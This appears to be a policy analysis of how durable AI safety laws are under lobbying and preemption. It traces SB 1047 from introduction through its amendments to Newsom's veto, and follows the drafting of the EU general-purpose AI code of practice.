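# How durable national AI safety rules are under lobbying and preemption, and how they compare with the internal rules of a single joint project

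## What a safety floor is for and the ways it can fail

National AI safety rules are legal duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The rules are meant to prevent large-scale harm, such as a model helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction or escaping its developer's control. Statutes usually identify frontier developers by the computing power they use in training, and sometimes by revenue as well. Since 2024, legislators in California, New York, Brussels and Washington have tried to write such rules. Other politicians and many technology companies have tried to block or narrow them, or to replace the various state laws with a single federal one, and some of their reasons are good.

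A regulatory floor is a minimum requirement that every developer in a jurisdiction must meet and may exceed. Some proposals would instead replace competing developers with a consolidated project, a single national or multinational organisation that develops frontier AI. Its safety rules would be the internal offices and decision rights it uses to constrain its own work.

### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is what developers give up to make an AI system safe. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, counts developer time, computing power and lost performance as well as money. If the tax were zero, nobody would have a reason to deploy an unsafe system. If safety took away all of a system's performance, the only choice would be between an unsafe system and none. The researcher Paul Christiano, who popularised the term, saw two ways to deal with a tax between these extremes: research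 that reduces it, and developers willing to accept it.

A safety floor acts on companies' willingness to take precautions. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) explained why competition weakens that willingness. Testing and delay cost a company money and may cause it to lose its lead. When one company cuts back on them, its rivals' prospects get worse, which gives them a reason to cut back too.

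In a hypothetical example, firms A and B compete for a market worth 100, and safety work costs each firm 10. If both do the work or both skip it, they split the market evenly. If only one skips it, that firm ships earlier and takes 70, leaving 30 for the other. Skipping also raises the chance of an accident that would hurt the whole industry, so each firm that skips adds an expected loss of 8 to both firms.

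| | B does the safety work | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **A does the safety work** | A 40, B 40 | A 12, B 62 |
| **A skips it** | A 62, B 12 | A 34, B 34 |

Whatever B does, A earns 22 more by skipping the work, and the same is true for B. So both skip and earn 34 each, although they would each have earned 40 if both had done the work. If a law binds both firms and the expected penalty for skipping is above 22, doing the work becomes the better choice for each firm regardless of what its rival does, and both earn 40. The work still costs 10, but neither firm has to fear losing 20 in sales to a competitor that skipped it.

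The floor in this example can easily fail. A law that binds only A leaves A with 12, far less than it would earn with no law, and A would be right to complain. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine has to exceed 44 to deter them. The firms may also oppose the law. If the shared accident loss is 3 instead of 8, two firms that both skip keep 44 each, more than the 40 they would earn under the floor. They would then lobby against it together, however much harm fell on the public, whose losses the table leaves out.

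The real industry may not be like this. Askell and colleagues, all at OpenAI when they wrote, assumed at least a moderate advantage to moving first but conceded that late movers often do better. They also argued that drug companies do not race each other to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market pressure have already raised the minimum standard. They had reservations about doing the same for AI because companies can move abroad and clumsy regulation can increase risk.

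*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) simulates three laboratories during a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that outdoes human scientists in every field. The takeoff lasted 18 months when the laboratories raced and 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power each could put into research. One laboratory slowing down alone achieved much less, because its rivals slowed only part of the way. The inputs are hypothetical, including an assumed 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, so the results are not forecasts. A floor requiring every laboratory to devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety, which left them free to race on speed, cut the risk only to 53.6 per cent, while the common rule on research cut it to 4.1 per cent.

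Firms may also hold back without any law, at least in theory. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, analysed two firms whose profits both end if disaster strikes. The firms race when the danger is low and may either race or hold back when it is moderate. When the danger is high, constant racing is no longer a stable outcome. Holding back is harder to sustain when firms cannot see each other's progress, which is an argument for disclosure rules even where they limit nothing directly. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, found that competition can push companies that build products on someone else's model to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. Frontier developers, which supply the underlying models, may invest too little because they do not collect the full value of their safety work.

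Evidence on how people behave in these races is thin. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), participants played in pairs and chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. Among 338 players, an unsafe choice was more likely after the opponent had made one, and also when the player was behind. This fits the two-firm story, but it comes from exploratory analysis done after the study's preregistered hypotheses about risk levels and risk attitudes had failed.

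### Four ways to lose a floor

A rule's durability is the likelihood that it stays in force, keeps its substance, and is enforced over a stated period. A safety floor can fail to do this in four ways.

Someone with a veto can block a safety floor before enactment, as California's governor did with the frontier-model bill SB 1047 in 2024. Drafters can also dilute it by reducing its scope, duties, outside checks or penalties. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes a broad Texas bill on AI discrimination that was narrowed before it passed. The final version restated existing anti-discrimination law, banned intentional violations of constitutional rights and made state agencies disclose their own use of AI. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that White House pressure gutted a Tennessee bill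 on frontier models.

A higher level of government can displace a rule that is already law. Vermont's requirement to label genetically modified food had been in effect for less than a month when President Obama signed a far weaker federal standard that replaced it. Some rules deserve to be short-lived, and this one may have, since a broad expert consensus held that such food posed no additional risk.

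A rule can also stay on the books while nobody enforces it. Colorado's AI Act, which concerns discrimination rather than catastrophe, was first delayed to 30 June 2026. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI then sued on 9 April 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the case against the state two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed that same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked enforcement within three more days. By June, legislators had advanced a narrower replacement.

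Five questions let us compare rules before and after such episodes: who is covered, what they must do, who checks, what the penalty is, and when the rule starts. In the two-firm example, coverage decides whether A is left alone at 12, and the duty decides whether the 10 is spent on real safety work or paperwork. The checker and the penalty together have to make skipping cost more than 22. A late start lets both firms finish the race before the rule applies. Colorado's law shows why all five are necessary. The act bound nobody in practice when the court stepped in, even though its wording on coverage and duties had not changed.

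Amendments need a further test, because some of them correct mistakes, such as wording that is broader than intended. The moratorium that Congress considered in 2025, a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, covered any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models or automated decision systems. Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, judged that these words might void Texas's general data-privacy act, because it lets consumers opt out of automated profiling. The proposals were not aimed at privacy law, so exempting it would have corrected an error. By contrast, a later version weakened the ban by shortening it from ten years to five.

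Two tests help distinguish an amendment that corrects a rule from one that dilutes it. The first is whether the drafters, shown the odd result the amendment removes, would have called it a mistake. The second is whether anyone able to cause the harm that the rule targets now has less to do, or less to fear from not complying. An exemption for university groups that could never afford to train a frontier model is a correction. A threshold that happens to release one of the largest developers is a dilution, whatever its sponsors call it. A dilution may still improve the law, because some duties cost more than the harm they prevent.

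### How federal law displaces state law

The US Constitution's Supremacy Clause lets federal law override state law, which is called preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, describes its forms. Preemption is express when Congress writes it into a statute, and implied when courts infer it from what a statute does. Courts may infer it because federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves the states no room, as with nuclear safety, or because state law conflicts with federal law. The laws conflict if a company cannot obey both or if the state's law obstructs a federal purpose.

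A few words in a federal statute can determine whether its rule is a ceiling or a floor for state law. Many statutes bar state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones, which makes the federal rule a ceiling. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court used such a clause to set aside California's slaughterhouse rules, even though slaughterhouses could have complied with both the state and federal rules. States may still enact duties that mirror the federal ones and let injured people sue over them. Floor preemption displaces only state laws weaker than the federal rule. Under the federal statute on electronic fund transfers, for example, a state law that gives consumers greater protection does not count as inconsistent with the federal statute.

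Savings clauses, which are provisions that shield state law from preemption, offer less protection than they appear to. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court relied on one to hold that a car-safety statute did not expressly bar certain lawsuits, but then held that federal law impliedly barred them. Courts also sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace state health and safety law, but the Supreme Court has applied that presumption inconsistently.

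Congress cannot just order the states to stop legislating. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a Supreme Court holding that a ban on state laws must accompany a federal scheme that regulates private conduct. When Congress has barred state laws, it has nearly always replaced them with federal rules, sometimes strict ones. Food manufacturers who feared differing state labelling bills in the late 1980s got a uniform national standard, but it came with tough rules that the states could enforce. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, also cites a deregulatory precedent from 1978, when Congress loosened federal control of airline fares and routes and barred the states from regulating them instead, but left most state aviation law in place.

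The case for one national rule is strongest for the activity that safety floors address. A developer pays heavily to train a large model once, then spends little on each additional customer and sells much the same product in every state. Differing state rules would therefore add costs without suiting local conditions. Haykel, a critic of the 2025 moratorium, accepts that uniformity would spare smaller firms heavy compliance costs, and Bullock accepts that premature state rules can lock in a bad approach, but both points are consistent with a strong national rule.

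### Who defends a rule after it passes

Theories from political science and economics predict different ways a safety floor can fail. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little. A safety floor puts its costs on a handful of companies that can calculate them, while its benefit, a somewhat lower chance of disaster, goes to everybody. Olson's argument therefore predicts vetoes and weakened drafts. George Stigler added in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and shape it to their own benefit, for instance by keeping newcomers out. His argument predicts that the rules that pass will suit the largest developers, and Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of government intervention at the frontier already say so. Together the two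 arguments can explain both corporate opposition and corporate support, which is a weakness, and they can be tested only by checking whose costs a particular amendment lowered.

*Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2001) summarises Terry Moe's theory that politicians who expect to lose power try to insulate the agencies they create from opponents who may inherit them. They write rigid mandates, limit political oversight and give the courts a larger role, even if this makes the agency work less well. In the American system this insulation can last, because the many veto points that make a law hard to pass also make it hard to repeal. In de Figueiredo's own model, however, when one side is fairly sure of winning elections, only the weaker side insulates its programmes.

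For AI, this suggests that safety rules should be written as detailed statutes, and that they will fail through neglect or displacement more often than through outright repeal. Veto points in Congress also help the states, since a federal override normally needs enough votes to overcome a Senate filibuster. The National Constitution Center reports that in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court overturned the 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal. Legislators designing a federal AI regulator can no longer count on that standard protection.

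Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* examines what happens to reforms after they become law. As Kelman (2008) points out in *How to sustain reforms*, the book covers reforms made for the general public, often against organised interests. AI safety rules are reforms of this kind. According to Patashnik, the reforms that lasted broke up the old arrangement of interests around a policy and changed the politics. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, he cited research that put a government programme's chance of being altered or ended at 4 to 5 per cent a year during its first decade, which compounds to about one in five over five years. Every AI safety law now in force is less than ten years old, and a law that pays nobody a benefit may well do worse than the average programme.

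A law can also survive in name but lose important provisions. The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health-insurance law, outlasted ten years of attacks but lost its individual mandate and several of its main cost controls. Patashnik advises creating groups with a stake in the rule and getting companies to make investments they would not want to write off. For AI rules, those groups might be auditors, insurers and the developers' own safety staff. A developer that has already paid for a testing team has less to gain from repeal than a rival that has not, and may want the rival to pay too.

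## California's SB 1047, from introduction to veto, 2024

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. It would have given California the first minimum safety standards for frontier AI in the United States. Both houses of the legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. By then, Wiener had weakened the bill by giving up much of its original text. Lobbying plainly caused much of that weakening, but its part in the veto is harder to establish.

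### The bill in February

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it, covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It also covered models trained with less computing if they were likely to perform about as well on the usual benchmarks. It set no minimum cost.

Most of the duties depended on a "positive safety determination". Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability, meaning one that made certain disasters much easier to cause. These included mass deaths from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and $500 million of damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or a model acting by itself in ways that would be crimes if a person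 did them. A developer that made this determination certified it, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division, and was exempt from most of the other duties.

A developer that could not rule it out had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and follow industry practice and guidance from the federal standards institute and the new Division. It also had to write a safety and security protocol setting out its tests, safeguards and conditions for a shutdown. It could not start training if an unreasonable risk of disaster remained.

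The determination required developers to swear to a forecast about a model that did not exist yet. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed removing what remained of this exemption. Its analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), lists the removal among the changes that clarified and strengthened the bill, presumably because developers could no longer exempt themselves by certification. By then the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. The committee described such models as so advanced that nobody yet knew of one.

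### What the legislature passed

The table compares the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) with the February version on the five questions about coverage, duties, checks, penalties and timing.

| | As introduced, February | As passed, August |
|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, or of similar performance | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that also cost over $100 million in computing, or of versions fine-tuned with 3×10^25 operations and over $10 million |
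| **What they must do** | Rule out hazardous capabilities before training, or adopt a protocol, safeguards and a means of shutdown | Adopt and publish a protocol, keep a means of shutdown, test before release, take reasonable care, and hold back a model whose risk is unreasonable |
| **Who checks** | The Frontier Model Division, with outside audits where appropriate | The attorney general, with compulsory independent audits every year |
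| **Penalty** | Up to 10 per cent of development cost excluding labour, then 30 per cent, with or without harm | Up to 10 per cent of the cost of training computing, then 30 per cent, only for harm or an imminent threat; also damages and court orders |
| **When it starts** | No delayed dates | Audits and these fines from 1 January 2026 |

In 2024 the two coverage thresholds applied to mostly the same models. As computing gets cheaper, a model could pass 10^26 operations for less than $100 million and so fall outside the bill. The bill let a state agency adjust the computing threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could lower the dollar threshold, which would rise each year with inflation. Dropping the clause on similar performance had a comparable effect, since a developer that found a more efficient way to train an equally dangerous model would have no obligations under the bill. The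 dollar threshold and the dropped clause both weakened the bill, though they gave small companies certainty about whether it covered them.

The change to the shutdown duty corrected an overly broad definition. The February definition covered copies and modified versions of a model on any computer in "a person's" possession, so developers who publish their models for anyone to download feared they would have to build in a remote kill switch. The final text limited the duty to models the developer itself controls.

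The February and August versions both gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model or a model acting dangerously without a user's request. They also required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model. The February version protected employees who told the attorney general that their company was breaking the law. The August version extended whistleblower protection to contractors and unpaid advisers, covered warnings about a dangerous model even where no law had been broken, and required an anonymous internal channel for complaints. It also had stronger compulsory audit rules than the June draft, which would have started audits in 2028.

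### The August amendments

The developer Anthropic made the most detailed request for changes. In a letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if the legislature made a long list of amendments. It mainly objected to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state sue a company over an inadequate protocol before anything had gone wrong. The company argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. It said that its own protocol had taken months to draft, with its chief executive involved, and had still proved full of ambiguities at the first product launch. It wanted companies to write their own protocols and to share liability if a bad one led to a catastrophe.

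The committee approved an amended bill on 15 August by 11 votes to 3. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, lists the changes and gives a reason for most of them. The fund sponsored the bill with two other advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

The change that weakened the bill most limited fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, which was close to what Anthropic had asked for. In the two-firm example, a fine above 22 deters a company from skipping safety work if inspectors catch every violation. If the company is fined only when skipping leads to harm, and that happens one time in fifty, the fine has to exceed 1,100, in a market worth 100. SB 1047 capped the fine at $10 million for a first violation by a company that had spent $100 million on training. The company could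 also owe damages, which had no cap, but it couldn't pay more than it owned, and the harms in question started at mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

The state kept some power to act before harm occurred. Under the February version, the attorney general could seek fines for any violation but needed harm or an imminent threat to obtain an order restraining the company. The final text nearly reversed this. It allowed court orders for any violation, subject to California's ordinary rule that the conduct must threaten irreparable injury, and it no longer named shutdown or deletion of the model as remedies. Anthropic had asked for a milder alternative to deletion and still thought the remaining power could be used to overreach.

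The standard of care changed more subtly. Before August, a protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, whereas afterwards the developer had to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing one. A company that took every sensible precaution but whose model still behaved unexpectedly could fail the old standard and meet the new one. Calvin's reason for the change was that models do behave unexpectedly. Anthropic had criticised the old wording and proposed that courts consider the quality of a company's protocol when judging its care. The final bill required this, and also required courts to compare the protocol with those of rivals. That comparison could reward a whole industry for doing little, although the bill made it relevant rather than conclusive.

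The new standard weakened the bill, but the change was defensible. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) notes that state law already holds people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care, so the new standard brought the bill closer to law that judges knew. The bill still added a duty to take precautions before anyone got hurt, a requirement to record them in writing, and a public official who could go to court.

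Anthropic also asked for the Frontier Model Division to be removed, arguing that its mandate was vague and its staff would have no experience building frontier models. Others, according to Calvin, worried about overhead. The amendments moved three of the division's jobs to the existing Government Operations Agency: updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. They kept the supervisory Board of Frontier Models and expanded it from five members to nine. But the bill no longer had an office whose staff had to read every company's certification each year and advise the attorney general on violations. Developers therefore had less to fear, though public reports and stricter auditing partly made up for the loss.

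Removing the perjury penalty weakened SB 1047 only slightly, despite the argument over it. The penalty would have applied to company officers who lied in a certification, and Anthropic said such criminal terms were not essential. Existing law on false filings to public agencies still applied without it.

Several of the other amendments were corrections, and some strengthened the bill.

| Change | Who asked for it | Effect |
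|---|---|---|
| Developers and cloud providers no longer have to publish uniform prices | Startups and larger companies, including Anthropic | Correction: prices had little to do with catastrophe |
| Developers record specific tests before release, not before training | Anthropic | Correction: nobody can list every test before a run lasting months |
| People who spend under $10 million fine-tuning a covered model have no duties | Open-source developers; Anthropic proposed a similar figure | Mostly a correction |
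| Contractors may use the developer's whistleblowing channel instead of building their own | Anthropic, which wanted contractors left out altogether | Correction |
| Developers publish redacted protocols | Anthropic, in place of filing with the Division | Strengthening |

Calvin lists two more changes that strengthened the bill: binding rules for auditors and fines for those who knowingly misrepresent their findings. Another amendment restated the ordinary rule that a developer is liable for a harm only if its model caused or materially enabled it.

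The fine-tuning change may have gone further than anyone intended. The final definition of a "derivative", or modified copy, covers models fine-tuned with fewer than 3×10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Read literally, it excludes copies fine-tuned cheaply, even though cheap fine-tuning is the easiest way to remove a model's safeguards. A court might have fixed this by treating such copies as the original model.

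Wiener refused some requests. The bill kept its identity checks on buyers of computing power, its 72-hour deadline (Anthropic wanted 15 days) and its broad whistleblower protections. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) said the amended bill was about halfway between the original and its own proposal, and that the benefits now "likely outweigh" the costs, though it was not certain. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI said in the Los Angeles Times article *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) that the changes appeased a couple of leading companies and did little for academics and open-source developers.

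Anthropic later became more critical of SB 1047. When it endorsed SB 53, Wiener's successor bill, in 2025, it contrasted that bill with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. That phrase describes the February 2024 text fairly well, but not the bill that reached Newsom, which Anthropic's own August letter had praised for leaving the details of each protocol to the developer.

### Supporters, opponents and votes

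OpenAI opposed the bill even after the amendments. In a letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) argued that federal agencies should handle weapons risks because they were a matter of national security, that states would compete with those agencies for scarce experts, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. OpenAI did not single out any duty in the bill as too expensive. It also said it supported three bills in Congress: one to give the federal AI Safety Institute statutory backing, one to widen access to research computing, and one to fund AI education. None of them set minimum safety requirements. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called the threat of departure a "tired argument" because the bill applied to any company serving Californians, wherever it had its headquarters.

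Meta's state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, told the Los Angeles Times that the company shared Wiener's goals but feared for open-source development, and called the bill "really hard" to fix by editing. Google also opposed it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would discourage investment and put arbitrary obstacles in the way of a competitive industry. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for a veto. But Elon Musk, whose company xAI would also have had to comply, posted on 26 August that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass the bill.

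Researchers were also divided. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, supported the bill. Fei-Fei Li, who built an influential image database and co-directs Wald's institute at Stanford, opposed it, mainly out of concern for universities and open-source work.

The most awkward opposition for Wiener came from fellow Democrats. On 15 August, the day of the committee vote, eight California members of the US House asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed: Ro Khanna, Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, then called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". The eight had written before the amendments went through, but they did not back down after seeing the changes. A letter of 19 August to the Assembly's Speaker, published by the House Science Committee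 Democrats (2024), said the amendments had added flexibility and clarity but that the bill's design still had "substantial problems".

State legislators were much more favourable. The Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1, according to the June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The official log, as copied in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, dates that vote to 21 May and records an Assembly vote of 48 to 16 on 28 August and a final Senate vote of 30 to 9 the next day. Press releases from Wiener's office gave slightly different counts, 49 to 15 and 29 to 9. Senate noes rose from one to nine while the bill was getting weaker, so the August concessions did not win back the support the bill had before the industry paid attention to it.

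Opinion polls on SB 1047 favoured the side that commissioned them, and their questions described the bill differently. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, polled Californians three times between July and late August. It asked about a law requiring safety tests and making developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions, and support rose from 59 to 70 per cent. David Binder Research, working for the Center for AI Safety, asked about requiring companies to test models for safety risks and found 77 per cent in favour. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told respondents that a new agency would decide how companies could develop AI, that small startups might pay tens of millions of dollars for disobeying state bureaucrats, and that businesses might leave the state. It found 28 per cent in support and 46 per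 cent against.

The Chamber's wording was more misleading. Under the final bill, a company could owe $20 million for a first violation only if it had spent at least $200 million on computing for a single model, which small startups rarely do. But the sponsors' questions left out all of the bill's costs. The results differed by about 40 points depending on the wording, which suggests that few Californians had a settled opinion on SB 1047 and that Newsom had little to fear from voters whichever way he decided.

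### The veto message, argument by argument

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, first noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He then accepted much of Wiener's case. He wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, that safety protocols "must be adopted", and that California might well be justified in acting alone if Congress did nothing. In conceding this last point, he rejected the central argument of OpenAI's letter.

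Newsom's main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. This worry was reasonable, since a modest model trained on biological data could be more useful to someone building a weapon than a large general one. But it was a poor reason to leave the large models without a law, because a second law could be added for the smaller ones. The February bill had tried to cover cheaper models of equal ability, but that clause was replaced with the narrower limits Newsom now criticised, in response to complaints about burdens on small developers.

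Newsom added that narrow coverage could give the public a "false sense of security". This counts against the bill only if a partial law would make people less safe than no law, for instance by persuading legislators that they had finished the job. That can happen, but he offered no evidence that it would. The bill would also have required protocols and audit findings to be published every year, which would tend to expose gaps.

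Newsom also objected in the message that the bill took no account of whether a company used its system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions". Rules based on context work well for discrimination in hiring or lending, where the harm comes from a particular use, but less well for weapons and cyberattacks. Someone seeking help with a pathogen would probably ask a general-purpose assistant, which nobody would have classed as a high-risk deployment. The developer is also the only party able to test a model before thousands of businesses build on it. Newsom had a point about cost, though, because every covered model would have needed a protocol and an audit, even if its developer sold it only for summarising email.

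Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who supported the bill, disputed how stringent the standards were. His passage-by-passage reply, *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, summarised most of the safeguards as an obligation to have a policy, disclose it and follow it. This slightly understates the bill's requirements, since it would also have forbidden companies to release models with unreasonable risks and required them to pay for audits.

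Newsom's last demand was that regulation rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and keep pace with the technology. He pointed to work under way at the federal AI Safety Institute and in his own agencies. Wiener responded in a KQED interview that people were already trying to cause the harms in question and that the issue was whether large models would make it easier for them. The bill also included ways to gather evidence and update the rules. Developers would have had to consider the Institute's guidance, record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to reproduce them, and report incidents, and the state could have revised the computing threshold every year. Companies held much of the evidence Newsom wanted, and the veto left them free to keep it private. His argument is stronger against the liability provisions, because courts would have had to decide what counted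 as reasonable care in a field with few settled practices.

### Why Newsom vetoed it, and whether the legislature could have overridden him

The evidence that lobbying influenced the August amendments is unusually strong. Anthropic sent a dated list of requests, and many of them appeared in the bill three weeks later. Wiener said in a statement quoted in TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" from the company. But Anthropic was not solely responsible for the changes, since the Assembly committee's June analysis shows that Wiener had already promised more work on enforcement and whistleblowing.

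There is no comparable evidence that lobbying caused the veto. Companies asked for a veto and got one, but Newsom might have made the same decision without them. His stated reasons do not settle the matter. Taken at face value, they call for covering more models, which neither OpenAI nor Meta wanted, and a governor who had simply yielded to companies probably would not have written that. His earlier remarks at a technology conference on 17 September are more revealing. He spoke of a possible chilling effect, especially on open source, a concern shared by Meta and many academics with no commercial interest in the bill.

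Newsom's political ambition, to which some observers attribute the veto, cannot fully explain it. He could not run for governor again, many people expected him to seek the presidency in 2028, and he might not have wanted to antagonize Silicon Valley's donors. But he might equally have wanted credit for a safety law that polled well. He also signed SB 53 in 2025, after an expert report he had commissioned, when his prospects and potential donors were much the same. Something about SB 1047 itself, or the strength of the industry's opposition to it, must also have mattered.

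Honest disagreement accounts for some of that. Anthropic had every reason to understand the text but remained unsure whether the bill was worth having, and Li and Wald had institutional interests but no frontier model to protect. Opposition inside the party probably mattered more to the timing. Members of Congress seldom ask a governor to veto a state bill, and OpenAI and the U.S. Chamber both cited Lofgren in their letters. Lofgren and Khanna represented districts in Silicon Valley, so their views may have reflected lobbying, their constituents' opinions or their own judgement, and the public record doesn't show how much each mattered. Most likely, Newsom was already wary of regulating California's most successful industry, and prominent Democrats made it politically easier for him to veto the bill. Lobbying helped to create those conditions, but we don't know whether he would have signed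 the bill without it.

The governor's veto stopped a bill that 78 legislators had voted for. California's constitution lets the legislature override a veto with two-thirds of each house, or 27 of 40 senators and 54 of 80 Assembly members. The bill had passed the Senate with 30 votes, enough for an override, and the Assembly with 48, six too few. Because 16 Assembly members had not voted, supporters could have reached 54 without converting any opponents. But Democrats would have had to defy a governor of their own party, and the legislature had not overridden a veto in more than forty years. Neither house tried, and the last entry in the bill's official log, dated 29 September 2024, lists the Senate's consideration of the veto as pending.

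## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, from first draft to enforcement, 2024 to 2026

The day after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the European Commission, the EU's executive, held the first meeting on a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Unlike California, the EU already had a law that placed safety duties on the developers of the most capable models. This law, the AI Act, had been in force since 1 August 2024, but it described each duty in only a few lines. The code was to spell out how developers could meet these duties.

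The Act had nearly omitted these duties. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed self-regulation through codes of conduct instead of binding rules for such models. The European Parliament resisted, and the compromise put binding duties in the Act and left the detail to a code. Companies that had failed to keep the duties out of the law could therefore still influence what the duties would mean in practice.

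### What the AI Act requires of model developers

The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks, have two tiers. Under the current text, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), every developer must document how it trained and tested its model, inform businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk".

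Systemic risk means, roughly, large-scale harm that arises from the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes it for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold, and sets no minimum cost. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computing but is just as capable. SB 1047 stopped covering such models when its sponsors dropped their clause on similar performance.

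Developers of these models must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and keep the models and their infrastructure secure. The Act doesn't list the dangers to test for or require anyone outside the company to do the testing. Its only deadline for an incident report is "without undue delay".

Until European standards bodies publish a formal technical standard, a developer can rely on an approved code to show that it meets these duties. A developer that neither follows a code nor meets such a standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Commission is likely to judge all developers against it. Its July 2025 guidelines suggested that non-signatories compare their own measures with the code and explain any gaps, and warned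 that they might face more requests for information.

The EU's penalties are much larger than those under California's SB 1047 would have been. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with yearly sales of €30 billion, that is €900 million. Under SB 1047, the maximum fine for a first violation involving a model that cost $100 million to train would have been $10 million. The Commission can also fine a developer before any harm occurs, and it can restrict a model's sale or order its recall.

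### Three drafts and a final text

The Commission appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs to write the code. They included Yoshua Bengio, who had supported SB 1047, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. About 1,000 people from AI companies, universities, civil society groups and the creative industries took part. The chairs published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. They missed the Act's deadline of 2 May and published the final text on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties took effect. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

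The second draft mostly filled in the first, and the largest cut to the list of risks came in the third.

| | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Systemic risks that developers must assess** | Six: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, manipulation, discrimination, automated AI research | The first four; others optional | The same four, plus a compulsory search for others | Weakened, then partly restored |
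| **Independent external assessment** | Sufficient expert testing before release, with details left open | External risk assessment before release, with exceptions | External testing before release, unless the model is as safe as a comparable one or the developer cannot find a qualified tester | Made more definite, then narrowed |
| **Incident reporting** | Without undue delay | Deadlines that depend on the harm | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days | Strengthened |
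| **Duties before release** | Safety framework, safety report and a decision on whether to proceed | Kept | Kept, but the full report may reach the regulator up to 15 business days late | Mostly kept; outside check weakened |

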